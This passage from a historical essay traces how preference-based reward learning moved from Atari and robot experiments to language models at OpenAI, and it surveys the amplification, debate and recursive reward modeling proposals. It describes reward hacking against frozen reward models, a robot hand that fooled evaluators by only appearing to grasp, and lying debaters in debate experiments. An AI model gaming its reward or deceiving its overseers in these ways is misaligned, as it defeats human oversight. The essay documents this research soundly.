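OpenAI also described a case in which human evaluators approved the wrong behavior. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to see. Yudkowsky had worried about systems that earn approval by mistake, and this was a small, harmless example. The problem was easy to fix because the researchers could see what had happened and knew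 what a real grasp looks like.

### Removing parts of the method

Christiano and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time, using synthetic labels, to find out which ones mattered. Comparisons consistently outperformed numerical scores only on the simulated robots, probably because rewards there varied so much in size that a clip's exact total was hard to predict. On Atari, the team reduced every reward to little more than its sign, which removed most of that problem.

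On the robot tasks, the team also tried having people compare single frames instead of clips, but matching the results from clips would have taken many more comparisons. Longer clips provided more information per comparison but less per frame. People needed some time just to understand a very short clip, but beyond a certain length, judging time grew in proportion to the clip's length. The team tried to use the shortest clips for which judging time was proportional to length.

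The most important test for the later history was of offline data collection, in which all the labels came from the start of training. The agents performed poorly and sometimes behaved bizarrely. On Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and they kept the ball in play by repeating the same sequence of shots forever.

An untrained Pong agent misses most balls and seldom wins a point, so its clips probably trained the reward model to penalize misses but gave it little information about how to score. As the agent improved, it reached long rallies that no person or program had judged, so the reward model's estimates for them were guesses. Leike and colleagues explained that such guesses can be too high, which reinforces whatever behavior produced them. Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback generally has to continue alongside reinforcement learning.

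### 2018: Adding demonstrations

People can only compare what an agent does. If an agent moving at random never does anything useful, every pair of clips shows two failures, and people's answers teach it very little. Comparisons are also a slow way to communicate, because a simple choice between two clips conveys at most one bit of information. In November 2018, Borja Ibarz, Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind and OpenAI tried to address both problems in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* by first showing the agent how a person plays.

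An expert game tester recorded three to nine episodes of each of nine games. The agent first learned to imitate the recordings and then played by itself, which produced clips for the first 500 comparisons. Training continued for 500 rounds of 100,000 steps each, and the system refitted the reward model only between rounds. When people did the labeling, they compared a new set of clips about every six hours, or roughly every 12 rounds. The largest runs used 6,800 comparisons. The team also replaced A2C with a version of DQN that keeps the demonstrations in its training data throughout.

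Most runs used synthetic labels. Adding comparisons to demonstrations beat pure imitation on at least seven of the nine games, with Private Eye the clear exception. Demonstrations helped most in games where exploration is hard, such as Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge, where agents made no progress from comparisons alone. In Q\*bert, about 1,100 labels with demonstrations worked better than 6,800 without them. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

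The average scores show how much the agents still had to improve. The "learned reward" column is for agents trained with demonstrations, the full set of synthetic labels, and extra labels that automatically ranked the expert's clips above the early agent's. The last column is for the same type of agent trained on the real game score.

| Game | Human demonstrator | Agent with learned reward | Agent with true reward |
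|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BeamRider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

Ibarz and colleagues described their agents as superhuman on Pong and Enduro, but the human scores on those games were low. The expert lost at Pong by an average of eight points and did relatively poorly at Enduro. Agents trained with a learned reward scored lower than those trained with the true reward on seven games, and much lower on Seaquest. One reason is that a comparison doesn't record how much better the preferred clip is. Compared with a clip worth 10 points, a clip worth 11 gets the same label as a clip worth 100.

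The learning algorithm also made a large difference. With synthetic labels and no demonstrations, the DQN agents scored 1,600 on Enduro, compared with 0 for the 2017 agents, but only 3,000 on BeamRider, compared with 10,000 for the 2017 agents. The feedback was therefore not always the cause of a low score in these experiments.

### Exploiting a frozen reward model

The Pong experiment left open the possibility that offline training failed only because the early clips were so uninformative. In a harder test, Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model from the end of their most successful run on each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. Each reward model had learned from thousands of comparisons over the whole of training.

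The new agent did not do significantly better than the original on any game, even though a finished reward model might be expected to make the task easier. It did much worse on Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted reward kept rising while the real score collapsed, because the agent had found behavior that the model scored too highly. This is reward hacking, the same problem as the circling boat in CoastRunners, except that the faulty reward came from a neural network rather than a programmer.

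The team traced the loopholes partly to timing. The models' total reward usually tracked the real score well over 1,000 steps, but less closely over 25. If a model gives its reward slightly before the agent picks up an object, for instance, the agent might collect that reward repeatedly without ever picking up the object.

Continued labeling largely corrected the problem. Once an exploit became common in the agent's behavior, it appeared in the clips, was rated poorly, and stopped earning a high predicted reward. In some runs, scores still dropped temporarily while predicted reward rose, especially when labels were noisy, but the team saw persistent reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen. However, most of this evidence comes from synthetic labels, and a program that reads the real score always detects when the agent is earning nothing in a clip, while people may miss it.

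### When people teach the wrong lesson

Labels from human contractors did better than synthetic labels only on BeamRider. They did similarly on most games and clearly worse on Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

Careless errors explain some of this. Ibarz and colleagues found that people mislabeled between 5 and 10 percent of pairs, somewhat more than the 5 percent expected if one answer in ten is random. In simulations, errors at this rate did little harm except on Montezuma's Revenge, which was very sensitive to them.

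The other cause was that people tried to be helpful. They were told to judge only the outcome visible in the clip, but they also rewarded what looked like good technique. The same tendency had helped on Enduro in 2017. On Pong and Breakout, people cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes benefited from dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. They also favored clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, and this trapped agents in repetitive, pointless behavior. In Montezuma's Revenge, the labeler marked down deaths, which the game's score does not penalize, and the agent learned to stay alive by doing very little.

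## 2017–2018: Why OpenAI's safety researchers turned to language

The experiments on Atari games and robots had shown that people could train an agent with little effort when a second or two of video was enough to judge it. Christiano and his colleagues on OpenAI's safety team were also thinking about tasks that are harder to judge, such as setting economic policy or protecting a large computer network. By May 2018, they were describing natural language as the eventual setting for methods that could handle such tasks.

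OpenAI's safety researchers gave three reasons for turning to language. First, people express values and complicated goals in words. Second, supervising a system on tasks too hard for its supervisor requires the two to exchange questions, answers and reasons. Third, since alignment needs language anyway, researchers have the least to build if language is also the task. The first two reasons appear in papers and talks from 2018 and 2019. Geoffrey Irving, lead author on OpenAI's debate paper, gave the third in a 2022 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*.

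### Expressing goals in words

In their 2019 paper on experiments with GPT-2, Ziegler and colleagues wrote that they expected people to need natural language to give AI agents complex real-world goals, because language is so well suited to expressing ideas about values.

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a DeepMind research agenda from November 2018, Leike, Krueger and colleagues pointed out that it is much easier to ask a machine for coffee every morning at 8 than to make it yourself at 8 for several days so the machine can infer what you want. Words can also describe things that have not happened, whereas a person comparing clips can only react to what an agent has already done. That is too late if a personal assistant has just sent an email it should never have sent. They hoped that a reward model built around language would also generalize in ways people could predict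 and be easier to inspect. They warned that this would probably take special training, which might teach the model to produce rationalizations.

These are good reasons to want language eventually, but they don't show that complex goals always require it. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip without anyone describing one to it. Comparing two pieces of text also conveys only a choice, with none of the detail in a request for coffee at 8. But text does give people more qualities to compare, because a summary can be false or misleading in a way that a shot in Pong cannot. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) presents this as a safety benefit, since training with text can take account of criteria such as not lying.

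### Amplification

The second part of the argument is about scalable oversight on tasks that people cannot judge unaided. In his April talk *Safety at OpenAI*, Irving (2019) warned that direct human feedback might break down once AI passes human level. He proposed having AI systems help people supervise AI systems. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had published three versions of this idea in 2018.

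Amplification divides a hard question into easier ones. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of deciding which of two designs for a public transit system is better. An AI could learn to imitate human opinions, but those might be poor. It could also learn from how real transit systems turn out, but each new result would take ten years.

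With amplification, a person gives smaller questions to several copies of the AI, such as which design would be more useful, which would cost more, and what could go wrong with each. These questions can be split again. To compare construction costs, for example, one copy might find similar projects and estimate what they cost, while another works out how this project differs from them. The person then combines the answers, which involves value judgments, such as how much risk to accept.

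Next, the AI learns to give in one step the answer that the person and the copies reached together. Copies of the improved AI then assist the person in the next round. At first the AI answers at random, so the person does all the useful work. Once it has learned to answer the simplest questions, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones, and it learns to answer those too. To save human time, a second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, and this model produces most of the training data.

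The scheme depends on a person with several copies doing better than one copy alone, even if the improvement is small and the division of labor is very inefficient. In an October 2018 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano compared the arrangement to 20 people overseeing one very slightly smarter person. He also described two common objections. Some critics thought getting such a team to be both aligned and smarter than its members was already the whole alignment problem. Others doubted anyone could make sure the new system would behave well in situations unlike those it had trained on.

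### Debate

Debate helps a judge find flaws by having an opponent point them out. In the version that Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate*, two AI agents play a zero-sum game in which they answer the same question and take turns making short statements. A person then decides which agent said the most true and useful things.

Suppose the two agents, Alice and Bob, are asked where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans toward Bob. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them sees no way to change the judge's mind. The debate never covers the beaches in Bali or the summer weather in Alaska, because each agent picks the objection it thinks will decide the matter. The judge hears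 only one of a vast number of possible lines of argument.

This works only if it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, debate could in principle let a weak judge supervise a much stronger system, and Irving and his co-authors used complexity theory to estimate how much stronger. They modeled the judge as a fast computer program H that accepts or rejects what it sees. Three formulas show how the judge's reach grows:

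- H(q): the judge decides question q alone.
- ∃x H(q, x): an AI offers an answer x, and the judge only has to check it.
- ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y): the answer x also has to survive every objection y that an opponent could raise.

If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question, perfect debaters can settle any problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with an amount of memory that also grows polynomially, even if the calculation would take impossibly long.

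Counting prime numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose Alice claims that there are 80,000 primes below one million, when the true number is 78,498. She also has to say how many are in the lower half and how many are in the upper half. The two numbers must add up to 80,000, so at least one is false, and Bob picks out a false one. Alice then has to split that half in the same way. After about 20 splits, only one number is left, and the judge can catch the lie by checking the addition and testing whether that number is prime.

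Human judges make mistakes that H does not, and they tend to accept arguments for things they already believe. In the 2018 interview, Christiano said he worried more about whether debate favors accurate answers at all, even setting human biases aside. He found it daunting to imagine a smart person who knows no calculus judging a dispute between two quantum physicists. In his 2019 talk, Irving guessed that debate could align much stronger agents if the judge's ability was above some threshold, but would get nowhere or end in disaster if it was below. He thought humans were probably close to the threshold, which left little margin for safety. Theorists have kept working on debate, from *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) to *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026).

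### Recursive reward modeling

In their research agenda, Leike and colleagues proposed a third method, recursive reward modeling. One of their examples is an AI that writes fantasy novels. To reward it, someone has to judge whether a novel is any good, and reading every draft in full would take far too long.

The person therefore trains assistants first. One might summarize the plot, while others check the grammar, character development or flow of the prose. Each job is simpler than writing a novel, so the person can judge the results and train the assistants with an ordinary reward model. She then uses their reports to judge the novels, and her judgments train the novelist's reward model. Once trained, the novelist could help judge something harder.

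The method assumes that evaluating work is usually easier than producing it. It also needs the assistants to cover every aspect of the work that matters. If none checks for plagiarism, for instance, the training gives the novelist no reason to avoid it. Leike and his co-authors left open whether small mistakes by the assistants would grow into larger ones at the next level.

The three proposals are closely related. The DeepMind team described theirs as a form of amplification, and the OpenAI team discovered debate while trying to understand amplification better. Christiano thought that amplification and debate would very likely both work or both fail.

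### Why the proposals called for a reward model that reads text

All three proposals need many more judgments than people can supply. In debate, a person cannot judge every practice game, so Irving and colleagues planned to train a reward model to predict the verdicts, as in the 2017 Atari work. They expected this to need less data than training the debaters, because judging a debate should be easier than taking part in one. Recursive reward modeling uses a learned reward at every level. The 2018 version of amplification trained the AI to copy answers, but its inventors suspected that many important applications would instead use a reward learned from the assisted person's judgments. By April 2019, Irving was presenting a version of amplification in which a person scores the AI's answers. To build any of these systems for real questions, a team would therefore have to learn how to train a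 policy against a reward model that takes text as input.

Text also makes the systems simpler. Leike and his co-authors gave the example of asking how many pineapples there are in Denmark. An expert might break this into questions about the population, how many pineapples the average Dane eats in a year and how long pineapples stay in storage. These questions are text, like the original, so a system can send them to copies of itself and combine the answers. Objections, explanations and summaries are also text, so a single language model can in principle fill every role, whereas an Atari agent can only choose joystick moves and cannot ask what a person meant.

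In 2019 OpenAI went further and called language a necessary ingredient of amplification and debate, because both try to get at the reasoning behind people's preferences. That claim is too strong, since the methods themselves don't always need language. In an example from the debate paper, a program proposes a brilliant move in the board game Go. A novice cannot judge the move, but she can watch two copies of the program play on from it and see which wins. Language becomes hard to avoid when no rules settle the question, as with the transit system, and someone has to explain why one answer is better.

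### The tests of 2018

The first experiments on these ideas used little or no language. Irving and his co-authors tested debate on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the whole image, while the judge saw only the pixels they revealed. One debater named the correct digit and the other a wrong one. They took turns revealing single bright pixels until they had shown four or six in total, and the judge chose the digit that better fitted those pixels.

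The judge was a neural network trained to recognize digits from a few random pixels. The debaters were search programs that explored 10,000 possible continuations before each move. The table gives the judge's accuracy on random pixels and the share of debates the honest side won, averaged over both move orders.

| Pixels revealed | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar can change its answer | Debate, liar must keep its answer |
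|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

In the last column, the liar had to choose a digit in advance, but the team tried all nine wrong digits and counted the honest debater as losing if any of them won. The honest debater still did much better than when the liar could adapt its story as pixels appeared. Most of the successful lies involved an 8 or a 9. A 5, for example, was easy to pass off as an 8, probably because the debaters could reveal only bright pixels. The honest debater could not show that the image was dark where an 8 would have a stroke.

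The team also built a website where people could play a similar game with words. Two human debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued about it in front of a human judge, and each could reveal one pixel. One debater, Alice, might truthfully say that the center of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. If the other, Bob, says it is a blade of grass, she can reply that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, and that neither is green. Bob can disprove any false claim about a color by revealing the pixel, so if he doesn't, the judge can take the claim as true. The team left formal experiments for later, but in informal games, experienced players found it extremely hard to lie successfully.

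The tests of amplification used five puzzles with answers that a computer could calculate. In one, a fixed rule moves each of 64 items to a new position, and the question is where an item ends up after a given number of moves. A question about 40 moves can be split into two, first asking where the item is after 20 moves and then where an item starting from there would be after 20 more. A hand-written program split the questions instead of a person. The AI learned to solve all five puzzles almost as fast as one trained directly on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the question-splitting program per puzzle, while direct training used tens of millions of correct answers.

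This showed that an AI can learn to answer hard questions by building on its own answers to easier ones, without ever being shown the correct answers, as long as something reliable splits up the questions. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the results did not show whether people can split up interesting real questions. They added that on realistic tasks, imitating the person who does the splitting might require a high-quality language model. The MNIST result has a similar limit, because its judge was a neural network rather than a person, who could be flattered, confused or bored.

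### The case for waiting

Language models were weak, which was the obvious reason to stay with toy tasks. Irving and his co-authors wrote in May 2018 that open-ended dialog systems were still far from human performance and difficult even to evaluate. Researchers would learn little about whether debate leads to the truth by watching two agents that could not hold a conversation.

Christiano discussed this problem in his October 2018 interview, when the host asked what prevented OpenAI from using debate or amplification right away. He said AI was not yet sophisticated enough for interesting debates, though simple versions might be just within reach. Researchers could study the methods in simpler settings until AI improved, or push ahead and start dealing with the messiness of human thought. He did not argue for language specifically in this answer. He thought it more important to find out whether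 the methods were a good idea than to get them running, and groups of people could begin to test that without a language model. The OpenAI team was working on a more convincing demonstration of debate, and he suggested that interested readers check back in six months.

Toy tasks also have a known right answer, which is why Leike and colleagues recommended continuing with games and simulated environments. Researchers can hide a game's score from the agent and use it both to generate artificial feedback and to check what the agent has learned. The Atari experiments with frozen reward models had just shown how much this check matters, since the predicted reward kept rising while the real score collapsed. Text has no hidden score, so if the reward model and the people who trained it share a blind spot, flawed results may look excellent.

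This is a strong reason to study reward hacking in games but a much weaker reason to study human judgment there, because researchers can't use an Atari game to test whether people recognize a misleading argument. Irving and his co-authors wanted to test debate in natural language with real people as soon as possible, and suggested starting with narrow kinds of dialog that existing models could manage.

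### Instructions in a simulated world

Researchers could also add language to a toy task. In *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (2018), Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues at DeepMind and the Montreal research institute Mila trained an agent to move colored blocks around a small grid according to instructions, such as to put a red circle directly above a blue square. The usual way to reward such an agent is to write software that interprets every instruction, but this gets harder as the language gets richer, so the team trained a reward model instead.

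The reward model learned to tell grids that satisfied an instruction from grids that the agent had produced in response to one, which were labeled as failures. The agent earned a reward whenever the model judged its grid more likely than not to satisfy the instruction. As the agent improved, more of its grids were correct but still labeled as failures. The team therefore discarded the 75 percent of the agent's grids that the reward model rated highest and used only the rest as examples of failure.

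The agent succeeded 99.5 percent of the time on 990 instructions about the positions of blocks, compared with 99.9 percent for the best agent trained on a programmed reward. When the team kept a tenth of the instructions out of training, the agent did just as well on those. It needed more than 100,000 example grids to perform its best, and it succeeded about 60 percent of the time with 8,000.

In a second task, the agent had to make shapes, such as an L of red blocks, and this time the team did not program a reward. People judged 200 of the agent's final grids and found 58 percent correct. The agent succeeded in 92 percent of cases with four blocks but only 24 percent with eight, where blocks of the wrong color got in its way.

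The team also tested whether the reward model generalized better than the agent. When they made all the red squares immovable, the agent's success rate on instructions involving red squares fell from 98 to 52 percent. Training the agent further against the old reward model, which was kept frozen, raised its success rate to 69 percent. The reward model still recognized correct results even though the agent had to find new ways to produce them.

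On the position instructions, Bahdanau and his co-authors could still compare the learned reward with the true one, which is a main advantage of toy tasks. The two agreed up to 99.5 percent of the time. But the language was very limited. A simple grammar generated the position instructions, and a program supplied the examples of finished shapes. The agent also could not ask what an instruction meant or give reasons for what it had built, and the oversight proposals depend on that kind of exchange.

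### Language plus X

Irving's argument is a reason to study language without the blocks, since that leaves fewer things to build. He told Filan that aligning a strong system for any kind of task would require language. Researchers who study robots therefore have to work on both language and robots. Bahdanau's group had to work on both language and a grid world, including a simulator and a network that could interpret images of the grid.

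Irving used this argument to explain his focus on language at DeepMind, where he worked by 2022, so it is poor evidence of what motivated OpenAI's researchers in 2018. He explained the earlier decision separately in the same interview. He, Christiano and Amodei had been studying safety methods through thought experiments and small mathematical models. The methods they wanted to build involved people and machines discussing problems, so they needed to test them in real language to find out what would go wrong. This account is also a recollection, but it fits what the three wrote about debate at the time.

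The economy argument depends on the other two. If people could align a robot well enough by comparing video clips, studying robots would not require language, and switching to text would save nothing. The argument also covers only what researchers have to build, but without the grid world they lose the programmed reward that let Bahdanau's group check its results. It does not show that lessons from text would carry over to robots, either. Irving himself expected systems that handle both images and text to need a combination of language and other methods.

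Text had the advantage of giving a small team less to build, and it was the only setting in which people could test the exchange of reasons directly. But choosing text in 2018 meant depending on a model that could write well enough to be worth judging, which was the least developed part of the plan.

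## 2018–2019: OpenAI's reflection team and the making of GPT-2

OpenAI's researchers first tried to train a language model from human feedback in mid-2017, about a year before they published the debate proposal. Christiano built a prototype with help from Alec Radford, who later led the work on GPT-1 and GPT-2. The prototype did not look promising enough to scale up.

The prototype used LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), then the standard design for language models. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and must store whatever it will need later in a memory of fixed size. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in June 2017 and which every GPT model uses, can look back directly at earlier tokens. Christiano did not explain what was wrong with the prototype, but its design may have contributed. Dario Amodei, who started OpenAI's safety team and was Christiano's manager,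 discussed the difference between the two designs in an August 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*. He said that some things are very hard for a network to represent if it cannot attend to the distant past. This limitation affects a model that summarizes long posts, because it must use text it read much earlier.

Christiano had planned to finish a language version of the Atari work in the first half of 2018 and to have a first prototype of amplification around the end of that year. He later said both timelines were about 2.5 times too optimistic. The first text results came out in September 2019, more than two years after the LSTM prototype.

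### A team of about four

Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI around the time of the prototype. He had worked at Google Brain on neural networks that prove theorems, and before that on computational physics and geometry for employers including Pixar. Christiano recalled that Irving wanted to start with RLHF and then go beyond it with debate, and that Irving was more convinced than Christiano that language models were the most important thing to study. In 2018 Irving started a larger team to work on fine-tuning language models.

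The team was still small. In *PhD or programming?*, an interview that Wiblin and Harris (2018) published in November, Daniel Ziegler said the whole safety team had about six people, with a couple more about to join. "Four-ish" of them worked on natural language. Having that many people on one project was new for the team, whose projects had often occupied one researcher, or one and a half. OpenAI's robotics group and the group training agents to play the video game Dota 2 were much bigger.

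Ziegler, later the first author of the 2019 paper, had been at OpenAI for about four months. He had taken leave from a machine-learning PhD at Stanford after two weeks and spent about six weeks preparing for OpenAI's interview. He and a housemate worked through a list of about fifty papers on deep reinforcement learning, reading one or two a day and reproducing a handful. This was good preparation for moving a method from Atari to text, though none of it was specifically about language.

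His job was to turn the researchers' ideas into working prototypes. He built models, ran experiments, fixed bugs and decided what to try next. The team also needed a website for collecting human judgments and better ways to run and track its experiments. It had just advertised for a software engineer, with no machine learning knowledge required. Christiano remembered the project taking a lot of engineering. It ran in parallel with GPT-2, so the team had to build much of its own infrastructure for training and scaling language models.

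Ziegler said the team was starting with simple things and had nothing groundbreaking yet. It wanted agents that could speak in natural language and perhaps take feedback in it, and he thought starting early would leave more time to make the alignment methods work. He said nobody at OpenAI cared about making agents do backflips, and that language was a step toward problems people did care about.

### GPT-1 and GPT-2

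Meanwhile Radford had found a much better kind of model, which OpenAI published as GPT-1 in June 2018. Radford and his co-authors explained that labeled examples for language tasks were scarce and unlabeled text was plentiful, so they pretrained a transformer and then fine-tuned it on a small labeled set for each task. Their reasoning had nothing to do with human feedback. Amodei told Patel that this work convinced him about language. Learning to predict the next word seemed to take a model "halfway to everywhere", because a little fine-tuning could then adapt it to many different tasks.

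In *We are near the end of the exponential*, a second interview with Patel from early 2026, Amodei recalled that GPT-1 had learned from literary text and that getting better at such text did not help much with other kinds. For GPT-2, OpenAI collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to. According to the journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025), Radford gathered the larger and more varied dataset, while Amodei and other safety researchers trained a series of increasingly large models. The largest had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), more than ten times as many as GPT-1.

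Amodei noticed that models were picking up skills nobody had taught them. If he typed in a list of house sizes and prices, the model would continue the pattern, in effect doing a crude linear regression. In *Building Anthropic*, a conversation among the founders of the AI company Anthropic, one founder remembered sitting in an English airport and using GPT-2 to write fake news articles. He messaged Amodei that it actually worked and might have huge policy implications. GPT-2's fluency also meant that Irving's team finally had machine-written text worth asking people to judge.

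### What "reflection" meant

By the spring of 2019 the team was called the reflection team. The slides for Irving's talk of 24 April divide OpenAI's work into capability, safety and policy, and its safety work into four subteams.

| Subteam | Task |
|---|---|
| Reflection | Learn what people want by asking them questions |
| Clarity | Find out what a neural network is "really thinking" as it performs a task |
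| Robustness | Find out what can still go wrong when the training objective is right, such as accidents during training |
| Foresight | Measure how neural networks improve with scale, to help predict whether and when AGI might arrive |

Ziegler had already distinguished the first task from the third. A safe system needs the right objective and must pursue it reliably. He said the safety team cared about both but had so far concentrated on the objective.

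The Reflection team planned to use the Atari method for a much more ambitious target. Irving wanted AI that was moral, honest and corrigible (willing to accept correction), but nobody had a satisfactory formal definition of any of these, so the team would ask people a great many questions about what was good and train on the answers. The team's name refers to its hope of getting answers people would endorse "after reflection" rather than their first thoughts.

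In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Amanda Askell, a philosopher at OpenAI, discussed one possible definition of an aligned system. Such a system gives the answer a person would give if she had been shown her biases, had all the world's knowledge and could think for as long as she liked. Philosophers call this end point reflective equilibrium. Irving and Askell were not sure that it is well defined for real people, whose moral judgments come from many parts of the brain at once. Removing a person's errors may not leave a perfectly rational person.

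Irving described a more modest aim when Greenberg (2024) interviewed him for *How can AIs know what we want if we don't even know?* He said he would go only a little way toward reflective equilibrium and then stop, because a very long chain of reasoning is likely to run into strange errors. He also said that reflection doesn't require people to put aside emotion or intuition, and that someone may think for a while and conclude that her first reaction was right.

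He also gave an example of how to get a considered answer with little effort. Suppose a person asks an AI for the best paper on some topic in psychology. To check the answer herself, she would have to look at all the other papers. Instead she can ask a competing AI to find a better one, and if it fails, that is some evidence the first answer was right. The text experiments of 2019 had no such step and only asked people which piece of text they preferred.

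### Experiments with people in place of AI

Bad answers can ruin a system that learns from people, however good its machine learning is. In a 2018 talk in London, Askell argued for bringing in social scientists. She and Irving published their paper on 19 February 2019, five days after OpenAI announced GPT-2. They still considered real debates in natural language well beyond current AI, so they proposed having two people play the AI debaters, one honest and one lying, while a third judged.

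The main question was whether the winning strategy is honest. This is harder to test than whether honest people usually win, because most people have little practice at lying in debates and a trained AI might have a great deal. The experiments need questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judge doesn't. The experimenters also have to remove clues that an AI would never give, such as a nervous tone of voice.

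Irving and Askell had tried a few informal debates, which showed how easily such an experiment can mislead. In the cat-or-dog photograph game, for example, a judge could make the honest player win by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible. The trick works because a human liar struggles to invent details that quickly, but an AI might not.

They also tried a question from theoretical computer science, roughly whether access to random coin flips lets a computer solve more problems efficiently. The lay judge sided with the dishonest debater. She had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater didn't realize it, so he didn't correct her. A single debate is little evidence of how often judges go wrong, but it shows that a debater can know the truth and still lose because he doesn't know what the judge is thinking. In the next attempt they let a judge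 ask questions throughout.

The April slides also suggest a way to measure how much room for error debate has. Researchers would choose a subject where they know the truth and reward debaters more for a successful lie than for an honest win. They would keep increasing the extra reward for lying until honest debaters started to lose. Irving hoped to combine such measurements with theory and extrapolate to stronger debaters.

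*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* also suggests that judges might improve. It draws on the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting, which found that some amateurs predicted world events better than many professionals, and that a short training course improved people's forecasts for a year or more. Irving and Askell hoped to find or train "superjudges" in the same way, but admitted that it would be hard to test them on the questions that matter most, where nobody has an independent answer.

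In *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), its announcement of the paper, OpenAI said it would hire social scientists to work on this full time. Several of its researchers had helped organize a workshop at Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences. By the second half of 2019, OpenAI had a "Reflection-Humans" team, whose main researchers were Elizabeth Barnes, Christiano, Long Ouyang and Irving. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues reported on its work in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*. The team was looking for ways for people who know little about a subject to get correct and helpful answers from experts.

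### From Irving to Christiano to Leike

Irving left for DeepMind in October 2019, the month after the first text paper appeared. According to Hao, he brought a memo from OpenAI arguing for scaling up large language models and soon circulated it at DeepMind.

Christiano took over the team at OpenAI. Its next paper, by Stiennon and colleagues, improved the summarization work enough that Christiano thought the method was about ready for use in products. Some members then began applying it to products. Ryan Lowe came to lead that effort, which became a separate team and produced InstructGPT. Others worked on simple tasks in which people needed AI help with parts of the problem. This work was much closer to the amplification prototype Christiano had hoped to have by the end of 2018.

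Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021 to return to theory, and Jan Leike succeeded him as the team's leader. Leike had worked with Christiano on the Atari experiments while at DeepMind and had since proposed recursive reward modeling, so he already shared most of the team's plan.

### Did OpenAI scale up language models for the sake of RLHF?

Amodei later left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic, which he runs. In a conversation among the founders that Anthropic released in December 2024, he called RLHF the "whole reason" for scaling up the language models, because the existing ones "weren't smart enough" for it. If he is right, the models behind the AI boom were first developed for safety research.

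Chris Olah, another founder, quickly complicated the claim by adding that the safety team had also worked on scaling because it wanted to forecast AI progress. He said good forecasts would help get people to take the team and its concerns seriously. Amodei agreed. Irving's slides support Olah's account, since they show that the Foresight subteam was doing this kind of work by April 2019.

There is good evidence that RLHF was at least one of the reasons for making GPT-2. Amodei told Hao in 2019 that he wanted a language model "that humans can give feedback on and interact with", one strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. He said this years before ChatGPT, and before he had his own company, whose strategy rested on combining safety with scale. Hao reports that Amodei began working with Radford because GPT-1 was too limited for this purpose. The failed 2017 prototype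 and Christiano's expectations also support this explanation. Christiano later said he had expected debate and similar methods to start working in interesting ways with models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, an estimate that was off by about two orders of magnitude.

"Whole reason" is still wrong because it leaves out Radford, who began the GPT series to make better use of unlabeled text. The GPT-2 paper, which Amodei co-wrote, described the goal as general systems that could do many tasks without a labeled dataset for each, and did not give human feedback as a reason for the work. Irving's slides list natural language as a "key capability" under OpenAI's capability work, separately from safety.

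Amodei had reasons of his own, too. He told Patel in 2023 that he came to believe in scaling between 2014 and 2017, starting with speech recognition at the Chinese company Baidu, where bigger networks and more data kept giving better results. He wrote the idea up at OpenAI as "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", and in the 2026 interview he said the document was not about language models in particular. (He dated it to 2017 but also remembered that GPT-1 had just come out, so one of the two recollections must be off.)

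The claim is weakest for the models that came after GPT-2. According to Hao, OpenAI researchers demonstrated an enlarged GPT-2 in April 2019 to Bill Gates, whose doubts were an obstacle to an investment by Microsoft. She also reports that Amodei wanted GPT-3 to be as large as possible to keep OpenAI ahead of its competitors. GPT-3's success was then a reason to build larger models. Amodei told the investment firm a16z that seeing it write simple Python programs made him think larger models would get very good at reasoning.

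The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that Amodei and his safety researchers joined a project Radford had started for other reasons, and helped build GPT-2 partly because they wanted a model that people could usefully give feedback to. It is much harder to say whether OpenAI would have built GPT-2 without them. Radford was already pursuing the idea, but in Hao's account, the safety researchers played a large part in training the bigger models.

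Radford returned to the feedback work two years after the LSTM prototype. Ziegler published the experiments on GPT-2 with seven co-authors, including Radford, Amodei, Christiano and Irving.

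## How the method was rebuilt for text

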